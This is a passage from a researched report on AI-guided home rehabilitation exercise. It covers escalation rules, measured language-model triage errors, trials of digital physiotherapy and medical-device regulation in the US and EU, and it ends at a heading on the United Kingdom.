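|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and call emergency services | Chest pain or sudden breathlessness; new bladder or bowel problems or saddle numbness; sudden weakness on one side of the body; sudden hip pain and inability to stand; a fall with an injury or inability to get up | The patient, who sees the emergency number at once; the clinic also gets a copy | If she doesn't respond to the screen after a fall, a staffed monitoring service calls her and then sends help |
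| Stop and speak to a clinician the same day | A swollen, warm or painful calf; signs of infection; new weakness or numbness in a leg; a near-fall or a fall without injury; pain above the limit that doesn't settle with rest; a sudden loss of ability; a request for a person | The physiotherapist on duty | After 30 minutes, the alert goes to a second clinician; after an hour, the software tells the patient to call an urgent-care line |
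| Next review | Pain that settles with rest but returns the next day; repeated failure of one exercise; repeated loss of tracking or low confidence | The patient's own physiotherapist | The software pauses the exercise concerned and does not make the programme harder |

The software should give emergency instructions directly to the patient. If it sent an alert about chest pain to a physiotherapist first, the physiotherapist would have to read it, call the patient and tell her to call an ambulance, and each step could delay the ambulance by minutes.

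Same-day alerts need a named person with time to answer them, because screening for rare conditions produces many false alarms. *Chiropractic spinal manipulative therapy versus physical therapist‐led exercise* puts the yearly incidence of cauda equina syndrome among people with low back pain at 0.27%. In a service with 10,000 such patients, about 27 would develop it each year. If every patient answered a weekly question about bladder problems and 1% of the answers were false alarms, the service would receive about 5,200 false alarms a year, or 100 a week. The question is still worth asking because late treatment can cause permanent damage, but the service would need a quick second step, such as follow-up questions and then a call, to avoid sending 100 people a week to hospital.

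Responding to requests for a person also takes staff time. *Utility and Safety of Artificial Intelligence for Patient‐Initiated Contact After Functional Rhinoplasty* describes a pilot in which Felix, a text-message chatbot for 26 orthopaedic patients after surgery, handled 79% of questions appropriately but only 31% without involving the care team. A company that budgets for software to answer nearly everything could leave patients waiting. Four of the 11 men in Evans and colleagues' study said they would value access to an expert, so patients can want a person even when nothing has gone wrong.

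### Fixed rules for movement

Tsakanikas and colleagues built a balance-training system that tells patients to stop when they sway too much. A sensor at the waist measures how fast the trunk tips forwards or backwards (*p*) and sideways (*r*), in degrees per second. The system combines the two for each reading:

combined speed = √(p² + r²)

The sway index is the 95th percentile of these speeds. In a 60-second recording, a two-second stumble makes up only about 3% of the readings, so it might not change the index. For live alerts, the system uses short stretches of recent data, in which a stumble makes up a much larger share of the readings.

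Three physiotherapists who specialise in balance disorders wrote the rules. Some rules apply to everyone, and others depend on how the patient performed at the start of treatment. Personal limits are useful because a level of sway that is normal for one patient may be a warning sign in another.

In a small test, five people with inner-ear balance disorders each did four one-minute exercises, and a physiotherapist reviewed the system's messages. He judged 85.5% of them correct, and the system missed 5.3% of the messages he would have wanted. These figures combine warnings to stop with ordinary corrections, so they don't show how often the system would detect a dangerous loss of balance. A warning can't physically support a patient, so the example patient needs the worktop even if her tablet measures sway perfectly.

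Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that puts safety cues ahead of cues about form and rhythm. One safety rule applies when a knee falls inward by 15° or more during a squat. They state that the safety label means only that a movement has broken a posture rule, and that it is "not a clinical injury-risk assessment". A patient with chest pain could easily take the absence of a safety cue to mean it is safe to continue.

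The same system ignores the camera when its average confidence across 17 points on the body falls below 0.45. This average can stay high even when the camera loses the points that matter most. If the camera locates 15 points with a confidence of 0.9, but the hip and knee of the operated leg with only 0.1, the average is still 0.81 and the system keeps using the camera. For the example patient's leg raises, a better rule would check the right hip, knee and ankle separately and stop giving verdicts if it lost any of them. If moving the tablet didn't help, her physiotherapist would look at the problem at the next review.

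### How well language models recognise urgent symptoms

Movement rules can't interpret a typed message such as "my shoulder is hot and I feel shivery". Researchers give language models cases with a known level of urgency to test whether the models can. Under-referral means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-referral means advising more urgent care than needed.

Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, tested GPT-5.2 Instant on 80 invented cases in January 2026. Of these, 24 were urgent cases with a red flag, such as signs of an infected joint. They asked the model to answer each case three times, once for a patient, once for a general physician and once for an orthopaedic surgeon. It under-referred 10 of the 24 urgent cases (42%) when answering for a patient, 6 (25%) for a general physician and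 3 (13%) for a surgeon. It over-referred only 3 of the 56 non-urgent cases.

The clinical details were identical each time, so the intended reader seems to have affected the advice. However, the numbers are small, and the gap between advice for patients and advice for general physicians could be due to chance. Most of the failures were reassurance or a lack of urgency, and patients are the readers least able to notice either.

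Gökmen and colleagues also used 20 pairs of cases that differed in one detail, such as a fever or a history of cancer. In six pairs, the advice did not change as it should have, usually in that it did not become more urgent when the warning sign appeared. A patient who now has a fever along with their familiar stiffness could receive the same advice as the week before.

More information helps more for some conditions than for others. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the models on the records of 160 real patients with low back pain. Half had a serious cause: a spinal infection, a fracture due to osteoporosis, a cancer that had spread to the spine, or multiple myeloma (a blood cancer). The models first received only the main complaint and then a 33-item questionnaire that included examination findings.

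| Errors that could delay care, out of 80 serious cases | Main complaint only | Full questionnaire |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 48 (60%) | 16 (20%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38 (48%) | 28 (35%) |

ChatGPT's errors on fractures fell from 12 of 20 to none, but its errors on myeloma fell only from 9 to 8. Myeloma often begins as ordinary back pain, and doctors need tests to diagnose it. These figures support asking patients a fixed set of questions instead of waiting for them to volunteer details, though they include wrong diagnoses and so are not under-referral rates.

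#### Disagreement about the error rate

The most widely reported test concerns ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that it advised less urgent care than needed for 33 of 64 emergency messages (52%). It advised more care than needed for 83 of 128 non-urgent messages (65%), mostly by suggesting a routine doctor's appointment. In a separate check, it recognised the emergency in all 128 messages about textbook cases such as strokes. The emergencies it under-referred all involved worsening asthma or a complication of diabetes, in which the danger lay in how the illness was developing. A slowly failing hip repair might pose a similar difficulty.

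*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 52% depends partly on the test's format. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the model choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of the same four emergency cases to six other models. Under-referral was 17% with the original format, 50% when the models answered patient-style messages in their own words, and 21% when they answered those messages with a letter.

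When the models answered in their own words, every under-referral advised same-day care, which ranked below emergency care on the scale. The 50% is therefore less alarming than it sounds, since same-day care may be right for a possible clot in the calf, though it could be too slow for severe asthma. The test also gave no credit for advice that depended on something the patient still had to check, although a chatbot could ask about it in a real conversation.

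Newer models had lower error rates in a test on breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. The table lists the tests that measured referral directly.

| Test | Model | Urgent cases under-referred | Over-referred |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gökmen and colleagues, answers for patients | GPT-5.2 Instant | 42% of 24 | 5% of 56 non-urgent cases |
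| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 52% of 64 | 65% of 128 non-urgent messages |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, original format | Six models | 17% of 48 | – |
| Respiratory questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% of 50 | 5% of all 150 |
| Respiratory questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% of 50 | 7% of all 150 |
| Respiratory questions | Grok 4.1 | 22% of 50 | 7% of all 150 |

The cases and definitions differ too much between tests to rank the models. Even at the lowest rate, 8%, a model would miss about one urgent case in 12. All these tests used written cases, and Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that real users tend to leave out symptoms.

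Passing a case to a physiotherapist doesn't guarantee the right decision, because clinicians miss urgent cases too. Alzhrani (2026), in *Clinical Decision Making, Red-Flag Recognition, and Scope-of-Practice Perspectives*, gave 131 physical therapists in Saudi Arabia four urgent written cases, including cauda equina syndrome and a spinal infection. Only 77 (59%) chose to refer the patient before treatment in all four. Their accuracy on a single case would be higher, about 88% if their errors were independent and equally common in each case. A human who receives an alert therefore also needs a checklist.

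### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

A clinician can read a fixed rule before anyone uses it, and the rule gives the same result every time. A model's judgement is harder to check. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) reduced the randomness of a model's answers almost to zero. The answers became more consistent, but the model still under-referred urgent cases.

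As with verdicts on exercise form, the model's confidence is not a reliable way to decide when a human should step in. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases where they missed an emergency.

Other people's opinions can also influence a model. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in borderline cases, a comment from family or friends playing down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. About half of the changes were towards less urgent care. A fixed rule about a swollen calf would give the same result whatever the patient's family said.

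Fixed rules handle ordinary language badly. A rule that searches for the word "swollen" would miss "my sock is leaving a deep mark on one leg", while a language model could connect that remark with swelling. Rules also cover only the dangers that someone anticipated.

Fixed screening questions and the model work best together if the model can raise an alert but never cancel one. The software would ask every patient the same questions about red flags, and fixed rules would act on the answers. The model would read anything else the patient typed and add an alert if necessary. If the questions missed 20% of urgent cases and the model missed 42%, and their misses were independent, about 8% of urgent cases would be missed by both. The real figure would probably be higher, because both depend on what the patient reports. False alarms from the two would also add up, which is another reason to have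 someone available to review them.

Gökmen and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, including automatic referral for set combinations of symptoms, such as fever with severe joint pain. They also suggest blocking reassurance when a red flag is present. In an exercise app, this would mean removing praise such as "Perfect form" as soon as a patient reported a red flag.

Developers have to test these safeguards as carefully as the model. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, a patient described suicidal thoughts. A crisis-line banner appeared for all 16 versions of the message without test results, but for none of the 16 that included normal results. A developer could run a similar test by adding harmless details, such as a good night's sleep or a low pain score, to a message about a swollen calf and checking that the alert still appears.

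### One session with the example patient

At 10:00, the example patient sits down with her tablet. Her physiotherapist has already assessed her, set a pain limit of 5 out of 10 and entered the clinic's phone numbers. She answers no to each of the questions on chest pain, breathlessness, falls, numbness and bladder problems. She is then supposed to compare her calves and report any swelling, warmth or pain, but she is wearing long trousers and wants to get started, so she taps "no" without looking. Her hip pain is 2 out of 10.

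She completes ten sit-to-stands. The software detects that her hips are moving to the left, gives her one short cue and saves two clips for her physiotherapist's next review.

On her fourth leg raise, the patient sways and grabs the worktop with both hands. The sway rule stops the exercise, and the tablet gives her instructions to hold on and sit down when she feels steady. A near-fall requires same-day contact, so at 10:15 the software alerts the physiotherapist on duty. It also prompts her to describe what happened.

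The patient types that her right calf has felt tight and warm since yesterday, but her daughter thinks it's only cramp. The camera could not have detected this because her trousers cover the calf and ordinary video doesn't show warmth. The language model matches her message to the question about calves, and the fixed rule adds a possible blood clot to the alert. The daughter's opinion doesn't lower the alert's priority.

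The tablet ends the session without praising her sit-to-stands. It tells her that a clinician will call today and that she should call the emergency number immediately if she develops chest pain or shortness of breath.

The physiotherapist on duty is with another patient and doesn't respond to the alert. At 10:45, it goes to a second clinician, who calls the patient five minutes later, asks about her calf and arranges an urgent assessment for that afternoon. At 11:30, the patient becomes breathless on the stairs, away from the tablet, and calls an ambulance instead of waiting for the appointment.

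## What trials with patients show

In randomised trials, sensor-guided exercise at home has worked about as well as physiotherapy in a clinic for chronic back pain. The home programmes used fixed cues, and a physiotherapist prescribed the exercises and followed each patient's progress. No published trial appears to have tested a language model that watches patients exercise at home and corrects their form, so nobody knows how such feedback affects recovery or injuries.

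### Sword Health's back pain trial

*Randomized-controlled trial assessing a digital care program versus conventional physiotherapy* (Cui, Janela and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2023) reports on 140 adults with chronic low back pain who were randomly assigned to eight weeks of digital or in-person treatment. Sword Health's *Comparative effectiveness* describes the trial as one of the strongest pieces of evidence for the company's approach.

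The digital group exercised alone at home with a tablet and two motion trackers strapped to the upper and lower back. The system gave audio and visual cues about their movement. The group also received articles about pain and a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The in-person group had two half-hour sessions a week with a physiotherapist, who could add treatments such as massage.

Physiotherapists were closely involved in the digital treatment too. One assessed each participant by video call, prescribed the exercises, checked the recorded data and adjusted the programme. Participants also averaged 2.8 calls and 19 text conversations with their physiotherapist, or more than two text conversations a week.

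The main outcome was the Oswestry Disability Index, a questionnaire about how much back pain limits daily life. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more limitation.

| | Digital | In person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disability at the start | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| Disability after eight weeks | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| Pain at the start, out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Pain after eight weeks, out of 10 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
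| Share of those who finished with a meaningful improvement in disability | 40% | 42% |
| Average number of sessions | 22.3 (24 recommended) | 12.4 (16 planned) |
| Dropped out | 16% | 34% |

The difference in improvement was about half a point, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 points in favour of the digital group to 5.8 points against it. Cui and colleagues considered 10 points the smallest meaningful difference, so this is fairly good evidence that the two treatments had similar results. The evidence that either treatment worked well is weaker, because the typical improvement in both groups was below 10 points and there was no untreated group to show how much of it the treatment caused.

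The physiotherapy evidence database PEDro gives the trial by Cui and colleagues 6 out of 10. It lost points because participants, therapists and assessors knew who was getting which treatment, and because too many participants were missing at the end. Of the 140 participants, 38 (27%) did not complete the programme, and the researchers estimated the missing results statistically.

Sword Health emphasises the lower dropout rate in the digital group, but the two groups had different rules for who counted as a dropout. Digital participants did after 28 days without exercise, while in-person participants did after missing four scheduled sessions in a row, which takes only about two weeks. The convenience of exercising at home may well have kept people in the programme, but the figures probably exaggerate its effect.

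The paper names Sword Health as the trial's sponsor, although, according to its acknowledgements, the work received no funding. Six of the 11 authors were Sword Health employees, and the author responsible for funding held shares in the company. An outside consultant did the statistical analysis.

The trial also can't show whether the movement cues helped, because the digital group received several other treatments at the same time and the researchers did not measure strength or range of motion as outcomes. The trial also does not cover patients like the 74-year-old woman in the running example. The typical participant was in their early fifties, and the trial excluded people who had had spinal surgery in the previous three months or whose dementia would stop them following a home programme.

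### Other sensor and camera programmes

In several trials of other programmes, the effect of feedback is also hard to isolate. Shebib, Bailey and colleagues (2019), in *Randomized controlled trial of a 12-week digital care program*, tested Hinge Health's programme for low back pain, which combined sensor-guided exercise with education, cognitive behavioural therapy and personal coaching. Albers, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Non-inferiority of digitally assisted outpatient rehabilitation in patients with back pain*, replaced the classes on back care with a digital version, while participants had the rest of their three-week programme at a rehabilitation centre.

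NICE lets the NHS use four digital programmes for low back pain, including Hinge Health's, on condition that the companies collect more evidence, so it evidently doesn't think the existing trials are enough.

Newer trials have tested systems that correct movement. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Assessment and Correction System* (2026) describes a randomised trial in people recovering from knee ligament surgery. Patients who trained with the AI system improved more in knee function, balance and range of motion than those in conventional rehabilitation, and they kept to their exercises better. But they trained under supervision, so someone could step in if the system gave a wrong correction.

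The app in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Recognition–Based Telerehabilitation on Exercise Capacity* (2026) is closer to the systems described in earlier sections. It used a camera to track 17 points on the bodies of people with high blood pressure, calculated joint angles, gave corrections and graded each session A, B or C. However, the trial measured exercise capacity, which can improve even when some corrections are wrong. The same applies to a trial summarised in the systematic review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026). In 47 people after lung cancer surgery, peak oxygen uptake rose by 3.66 mL/kg/min with AI-guided exercise at home, compared with 1.09 in the control group.

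### How the trials counted harm

Cui and colleagues' trial is one of the few to compare adverse events in supervised and unsupervised exercise. An adverse event is any medical problem during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. The rate was 17.5% in the digital group and 10.5% in the in-person group. None was serious, and the researchers judged that none was related to the programmes.

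The paper gives only percentages, but these and the result of its statistical test are consistent with 11 of 63 people in the digital group and 6 of 57 in the in-person group. With so few events, the true rate in the digital group could be from about 5 percentage points lower to 19 points higher than in the in-person group. A trial would need about 380 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one observed.

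The digital group also did almost twice as many recorded sessions. If each affected person had one event, the rates were 0.78 per 100 sessions in the digital group and 0.85 in the in-person group. Exercising alone was therefore not clearly riskier per session, though the in-person group also had home exercises, which nobody counted. An app that leads patients to exercise more often can raise the number of injuries per patient even if each session is as safe as before.

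These figures depend on participants and physiotherapists contacting the researchers when something happened, as they had been told to do. In the clinic, a physiotherapist saw the patient at each session and could notice a limp or ask about a bruise, while patients at home had to decide for themselves whether an event was worth reporting. The digital group rated pain and fatigue after every session, but a painless fall would not show up in those ratings.

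The table compares these results with those of two other trials. *Feasibility, acceptability, and functional outcomes of a home-based exergaming telerehabilitation program* (2026) describes a small pilot in which adults with disabilities exercised at home by playing video games that tracked their movement.

| Trial and group | Who was present | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, digital | Nobody; a physiotherapist followed progress remotely | 17.5%, none serious |
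| Cui and colleagues, in person | A physiotherapist | 10.5%, none serious |
| Exercise games at home | A caregiver whose competence the researchers had checked | No events, falls or near-falls |
| Knee ligament surgery | A supervisor | No serious events |

The clean safety record of the exercise games is weak evidence that patients can use them safely alone at home. A caregiver attended every session, a therapist reviewed progress by video each week, and the researchers excluded people at high risk of falling who had no suitable caregiver. They state that their results don't show home exercise games to be safe for this population in general. The sensors also had trouble with seated exercises and walking frames, and the affected participant's programme stopped until someone fixed the problem.

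Companies can also collect reports of safety problems after an app goes on sale. *Using Postmarket Surveillance to Assess Safety-Related Events in a Digital Rehabilitation App* used such reports for Kaia Health's app. This method can cover many more people than a trial, but it misses falls that nobody reports.

The number of falls recorded depends on how researchers or companies collect reports. Suppose two apps each have 100 users, and ten users of each app fall. The first company asks every user about falls each week and learns of nine. The second waits for users to report falls and learns of two, so its app would appear more than four times as safe. Researchers running a trial with hip fracture patients should therefore ask everyone in both groups about falls, near-falls and new pain at fixed intervals. They should also contact anyone who stops answering, because a patient who has broken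 her other hip may disappear from the app's data.

### Language models with real patients

*Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* (Cha, 2026) reviewed 42 studies published up to July 2026. Most tested how a model answered questions or responded to invented cases. Only one, a case report, measured how a patient fared after treatment involving a language model, and a therapist delivered that treatment. Cha excluded preprints and studies that dealt only with patient education, so the review doesn't cover every pilot.

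Most trials of language models with patients have been about information and motivation. Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, randomly assigned adults with osteoporosis to a chatbot or to traditional health education at a hospital. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* summarises a 2025 pilot trial of 36 patients by Oh and colleagues, in which those who used a generative chatbot were more physically active than the control group. Neither chatbot was meant to judge movements, so neither trial can show how often patients receive a false correction or what happens when they follow it.

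#### Flok Health in the NHS

Flok Health's AI physiotherapy service is probably the best known in Britain. Patients with back pain have video appointments through an app, with no clinician on the call. According to *NHS Lothian Trial AI Digital Back Pain Clinic* (Smith-Garrett, 2026), the service assesses patients, prescribes exercises and provides education and coaching.

The physiotherapist on the screen is a real person on video. Health Tech World's *England's first AI-run NHS physio clinic halves back pain waiting list* (2025) explains that the app uses recordings and tailors its automated responses to what the patient reports. Software chooses and assembles the clips, so the patient hears pre-recorded words, not text that a language model generates during the appointment. These accounts don't describe the app watching patients exercise and correcting their form.

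More than 1,000 NHS staff with back pain used Flok in three-month pilots in 2023, according to NHS Lothian's *UK's first AI physio clinic trialled by NHS to tackle wait times* (2024). The company followed up the patients it had redirected to other care and knew of no missed red flags. This is weak evidence of safety, because any patient with a missed red flag would not have been redirected. Serious conditions are also rare. At the yearly rate of cauda equina syndrome given earlier (0.27% of people with back pain), 1,000 patients would have fewer than one case in three months on average.

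A larger pilot began in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough in February 2025. Over 12 weeks, more than 2,500 patients used the service, and the local NHS trust says the back pain waiting list fell by over 50% (Digital Health, *AI physio clinic more than halves NHS back pain waiting list*). Most patients rated the experience as equal to or better than face-to-face physiotherapy (McMillan, 2025, *AI-powered physiotherapy clinic given thumbs-up by MSK patients*).

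These are real benefits for access, but a shorter waiting list isn't evidence that patients' backs improved, because the list shrinks whenever patients move to another service. Without a comparison group, the ratings can't show how the same patients would have done with a physiotherapist or a leaflet.

NHS Lothian's pilot, which began in July 2024, should provide better evidence. *AI Physio Pathway*, from the Scottish health innovation body HISES, sets out a plan to evaluate effectiveness, safety, costs, and patients' outcomes and experience. Flok itself would collect most of the data, and NHS Lothian's analysts would add some. The results don't appear to have been published yet.

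The table shows who wrote the words that patients saw or heard. It includes the standardised-patient study for comparison, although that study involved no real patients.

| Trial or service | Purpose | Words the patient received |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Movement cues and physiotherapy | Fixed cues, plus messages from a physiotherapist |
| Flok Health | Assessment, exercise prescription and coaching | Pre-recorded |
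| Huang and colleagues | Osteoporosis education | Generated |
| Oh and colleagues | Encouraging physical activity | Generated |
| Case report in Cha's review | Rehabilitation | Delivered through a therapist |
| Kim and colleagues | Arm exercises for an actor | A therapist's instructions, which a model turned into software |

### What a language model changes

The earlier trials provide good evidence that some patients can do a prescribed programme at home and improve. But they tested a combination of fixed cues, particular sensors and a physiotherapist, so a company that replaces one of these is offering a different treatment from the one tested.

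If a programme contains 60 fixed cues, a physiotherapist can read them all before the trial starts, and the results reflect what those cues do to patients. The software may play a cue at the wrong moment, but it can't play an instruction to bend a hip beyond the surgeon's limit unless somebody wrote it. A language model can produce a new sentence in every session, including sentences that no trial participant received.

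Much of the conversation in Cui and colleagues' trial was between patients and physiotherapists. A company that used a model to answer those messages would be replacing a part of the treatment that may have kept people exercising. *Remote Therapeutic Monitoring Enhances Adherence to a Home Exercise Program* (2026) suggests that such contact matters. The 111 people in its analysis had had a stroke at least six months earlier and were supposed to do 15 hours of video game exercises at home over three weeks. Remote monitoring by therapists increased their exercise time by 3.3 hours, and each extra consultation was associated with about 34 more minutes of exercise. A chatbot might have a similar effect, but patients may find it easier to ignore than a therapist.

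Sword Health's product has changed since the trial. Hill writes in *The benefits of at-home physiotherapy* that patients now need only a phone or tablet app, which tracks their movement without the two trackers. Sessions last 10 to 15 minutes, compared with 20 in the trial. Each patient still has a physiotherapist. The new version may be just as good, but the trial did not test its measurements, and camera systems make different errors from body-worn sensors.

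The changes could also be improvements. *Large Language Model–Based Agents for Physical Activity and Cognitive Training* (2026) reports that many people found earlier scripted agents frustrating because they accepted only a narrow range of replies. A patient who can explain in her own words why she leans to the left may get more useful advice than one who is repeatedly told to stand up straight. But a more persuasive app has its own risks. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* covers a trial of 62 people in which those with an app that adapted through reinforcement learning, or trial and error, enjoyed it more and exercised harder than those with a standard app. Exercising harder may be unsafe for someone four weeks after a hip repair, even if it may be good for a healthy adult.

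Trials also take a long time compared with how often software changes. Treatment in Cui and colleagues' trial took 16 months, and the paper was published more than eight months later. A developer could replace its language model several times in that time. Repeating the trial after every update is unrealistic, so developers need to combine occasional trials with the technical tests described earlier and continuous monitoring of patients.

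### Compared with a paper sheet or a waiting list

Supporters of AI feedback can reasonably argue that it should be compared with what many patients would otherwise get, which is a paper exercise sheet or nothing, rather than with a physiotherapist in the room. Even imperfect software could help these patients. NHS Lothian says that more than 300,000 people in the UK are waiting for physiotherapy and that 26% of them have waited over three months.

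*Effectiveness of digital physiotherapy interventions in patients with knee osteoarthritis* (2025) reviewed pain results from 24 randomised trials with 3,398 participants. It concluded that digital physiotherapy was at least as good as conventional physiotherapy or home exercise from paper handouts. In nine trials, patients treated through video calls, apps or websites had significantly less pain than those given non-digital treatment.

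The benefit depended on the type of digital treatment. Four studies of telephone calls and text messages found no additional benefit, and results for video games were mixed. The three newest trials found no significant difference in pain between telerehabilitation and conventional physiotherapy. Because the results varied so much, the reviewers did not average them. They also grouped paper handouts with conventional physiotherapy, so their conclusion includes no separate estimate of how much better an app is than paper.

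*Application of artificial intelligence in postoperative orthopedic rehabilitation* (2026), a scoping review, reports higher satisfaction and compliance with AI-assisted rehabilitation after surgery than with standard methods, and fewer secondary fractures. Fewer fractures would matter a great deal to the example patient, but the systems differed widely, and many also alerted clinicians or reminded patients to exercise. Either feature could have improved the results even if the feedback on form was no better.

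A weak comparison can make a chatbot look more effective than it is. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (2026) warns that trials often compare a highly engaging chatbot with minimal education. Patients may then report less pain partly because they enjoy the attention or expect the new technology to work. This is a problem if a company claims that the movement corrections caused the improvement, because a cheaper app with reminders and no camera might have done just as well. It matters little to a health service that only wants to know whether to replace its leaflets.

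Comparing a programme with a waiting list gives stronger evidence of its benefits than of its safety. People on a waiting list still expect to be examined by a physiotherapist, but someone who starts using an app and leaves the list may miss that examination. A trial should therefore count delayed diagnoses in both groups, as well as falls and injuries during exercise.

The argument is strongest for programmes like those already tested, in which a physiotherapist sets the exercises and stays in contact. For generated feedback, it is a good reason to run a trial. Researchers could give three groups of patients the same exercises and the same amount of contact with a physiotherapist. One group would get a paper sheet, the second a camera app with fixed cues, and the third the same app with cues from a language model. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the app was better than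 paper, and comparing the last two, what the language model added. If the example patient took part, a physiotherapist who didn't know her group could measure how much weight she put on her right leg before and after the programme.

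## What regulators and professional bodies require

Software that corrects exercises as part of a patient's treatment is generally a medical device, while the same software sold as a fitness coach may not be one. The classification depends mainly on the purpose the manufacturer states. Device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom requires manufacturers to show that a device is safe and does what they claim, but sets no minimum accuracy for exercise feedback. Professional bodies hold physiotherapists accountable for how they use AI in a patient's care.

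### When feedback makes an app a medical device

Regulators determine a product's purpose from its label, instructions and advertising. If the purpose is to diagnose, monitor or treat a disease or injury, the product is normally a medical device. A small-print disclaimer such as "not medical advice" does little to change this if the advertising promises recovery from hip surgery.

The same sentence of feedback can therefore fall on either side.

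| Feedback | Probably not a device | Probably a device |
|---|---|---|
| "Bend your knee further" | A squat class for healthy adults | A programme to restore movement after a knee replacement |
| "Your knee is healing well" | An app that only passes on a message from the physiotherapist | An app that reaches this verdict from its own measurements |

The first sentence is an instruction about movement, so its regulatory status depends on who the app is for. The second is a judgement about an injury, which suggests a medical purpose even in an app marketed as a fitness coach. A language model might generate such a judgement even if the developer didn't intend it, so the developer has to restrict what the model can tell users and test whether the restriction works.

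The MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK. Its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop on how new functions and real-world use can take a device beyond its stated purpose and change its risk class. One of the products considered was TORTUS, a language-model tool for recording consultations, which its manufacturer had declared to be in Class I, the lowest risk class.

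According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the MHRA does not regulate products as medical devices if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. A feature that summarises the example patient's video call for her physiotherapist might therefore fall outside medical device law, while a feature in the same app that corrects her leg raises would not.

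### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same definition of a device whether or not a product contains a language model. It calls a device "GenAI-enabled" when generative AI is integral to the device's output or functionality. A product that uses a language model only to word corrections to a patient's exercise would probably count, because the patient acts on those words.

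Under its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, the FDA does not actively regulate low-risk products whose only purpose is to support a healthy lifestyle. A fitness coaching product for healthy adults could qualify. The guidance also allows some claims about living well with a chronic condition, such as type 2 diabetes. But it does not cover products offered to restore movement after a hip repair, because that is treatment of an injury.

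US law also exempts some clinical decision-support software, but only if it supports health professionals who can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026 too. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. Software that reports to the physiotherapist might not qualify either if its reports depend on its own analysis of camera or sensor data, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images or patterns in signals.

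A third policy is more lenient toward exercise apps. The FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for software that uses video or games to motivate patients to do their physical therapy exercises at home. A company could argue that this policy covers its AI coach. The argument is reasonable for an app that counts repetitions and offers encouragement, but weak for one that tells a woman four weeks after surgery to lift her leg higher.

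Even when an app is a medical device, the FDA may not have reviewed it before sale. "Measuring exercise equipment", a category that includes equipment for restoring movement to joints, is generally exempt from this review. A product may lose the exemption if its technology is fundamentally different from that of earlier products of its type. Generated feedback could well be different enough, so an exemption for a product's sensors and fixed cues may not cover a language model.

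The FDA can approve a plan for future changes to devices it reviews. In the plan, the manufacturer describes what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what results it will accept. Such a plan suits a scheduled update to pose estimation software better than a switch to a new language model, whose errors may be quite different.

### European Union

The Medical Device Regulation places software in Class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The software is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most software that corrects rehabilitation exercises would probably be in Class IIa. The example patient's app is arguably in Class IIb, since bad advice could damage the repair and lead to another operation.

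An independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess devices in Class IIa and above, but manufacturers can certify most Class I software themselves. They therefore have a reason to describe their software's feedback as motivation instead of treatment.

The class also determines whether the strictest parts of the EU's AI Act apply. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. A Class IIa exercise coach would be high-risk, but a self-certified Class I app would not.

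High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Their instructions must state the level of accuracy and how the manufacturer measured it. The systems must also allow effective human oversight by people who can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act requires measures to keep these people aware of automation bias, which affected even experienced therapists in Lee and Chew's experiment.

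These duties are better suited to clinics than to home use. A clinic that provides the app must assign oversight to competent people, but a patient who buys it herself has no such duty because the Act does not treat private users as deployers. The manufacturer would have to build the safeguards into the product, and it is unclear how much human oversight would remain while she exercises alone.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to medical-device software, and the earlier one to a separate list of high-risk uses that includes recruitment and emergency patient triage. An app that triaged emergencies as well as correcting exercises might therefore have to comply sooner.

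Products already on the market when the AI Act's duties for medical devices take effect have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing the language model could be such a change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing both these duties and the classification rule for software, so companies planning for 2028 also need to track that proposal.

### United Kingdom

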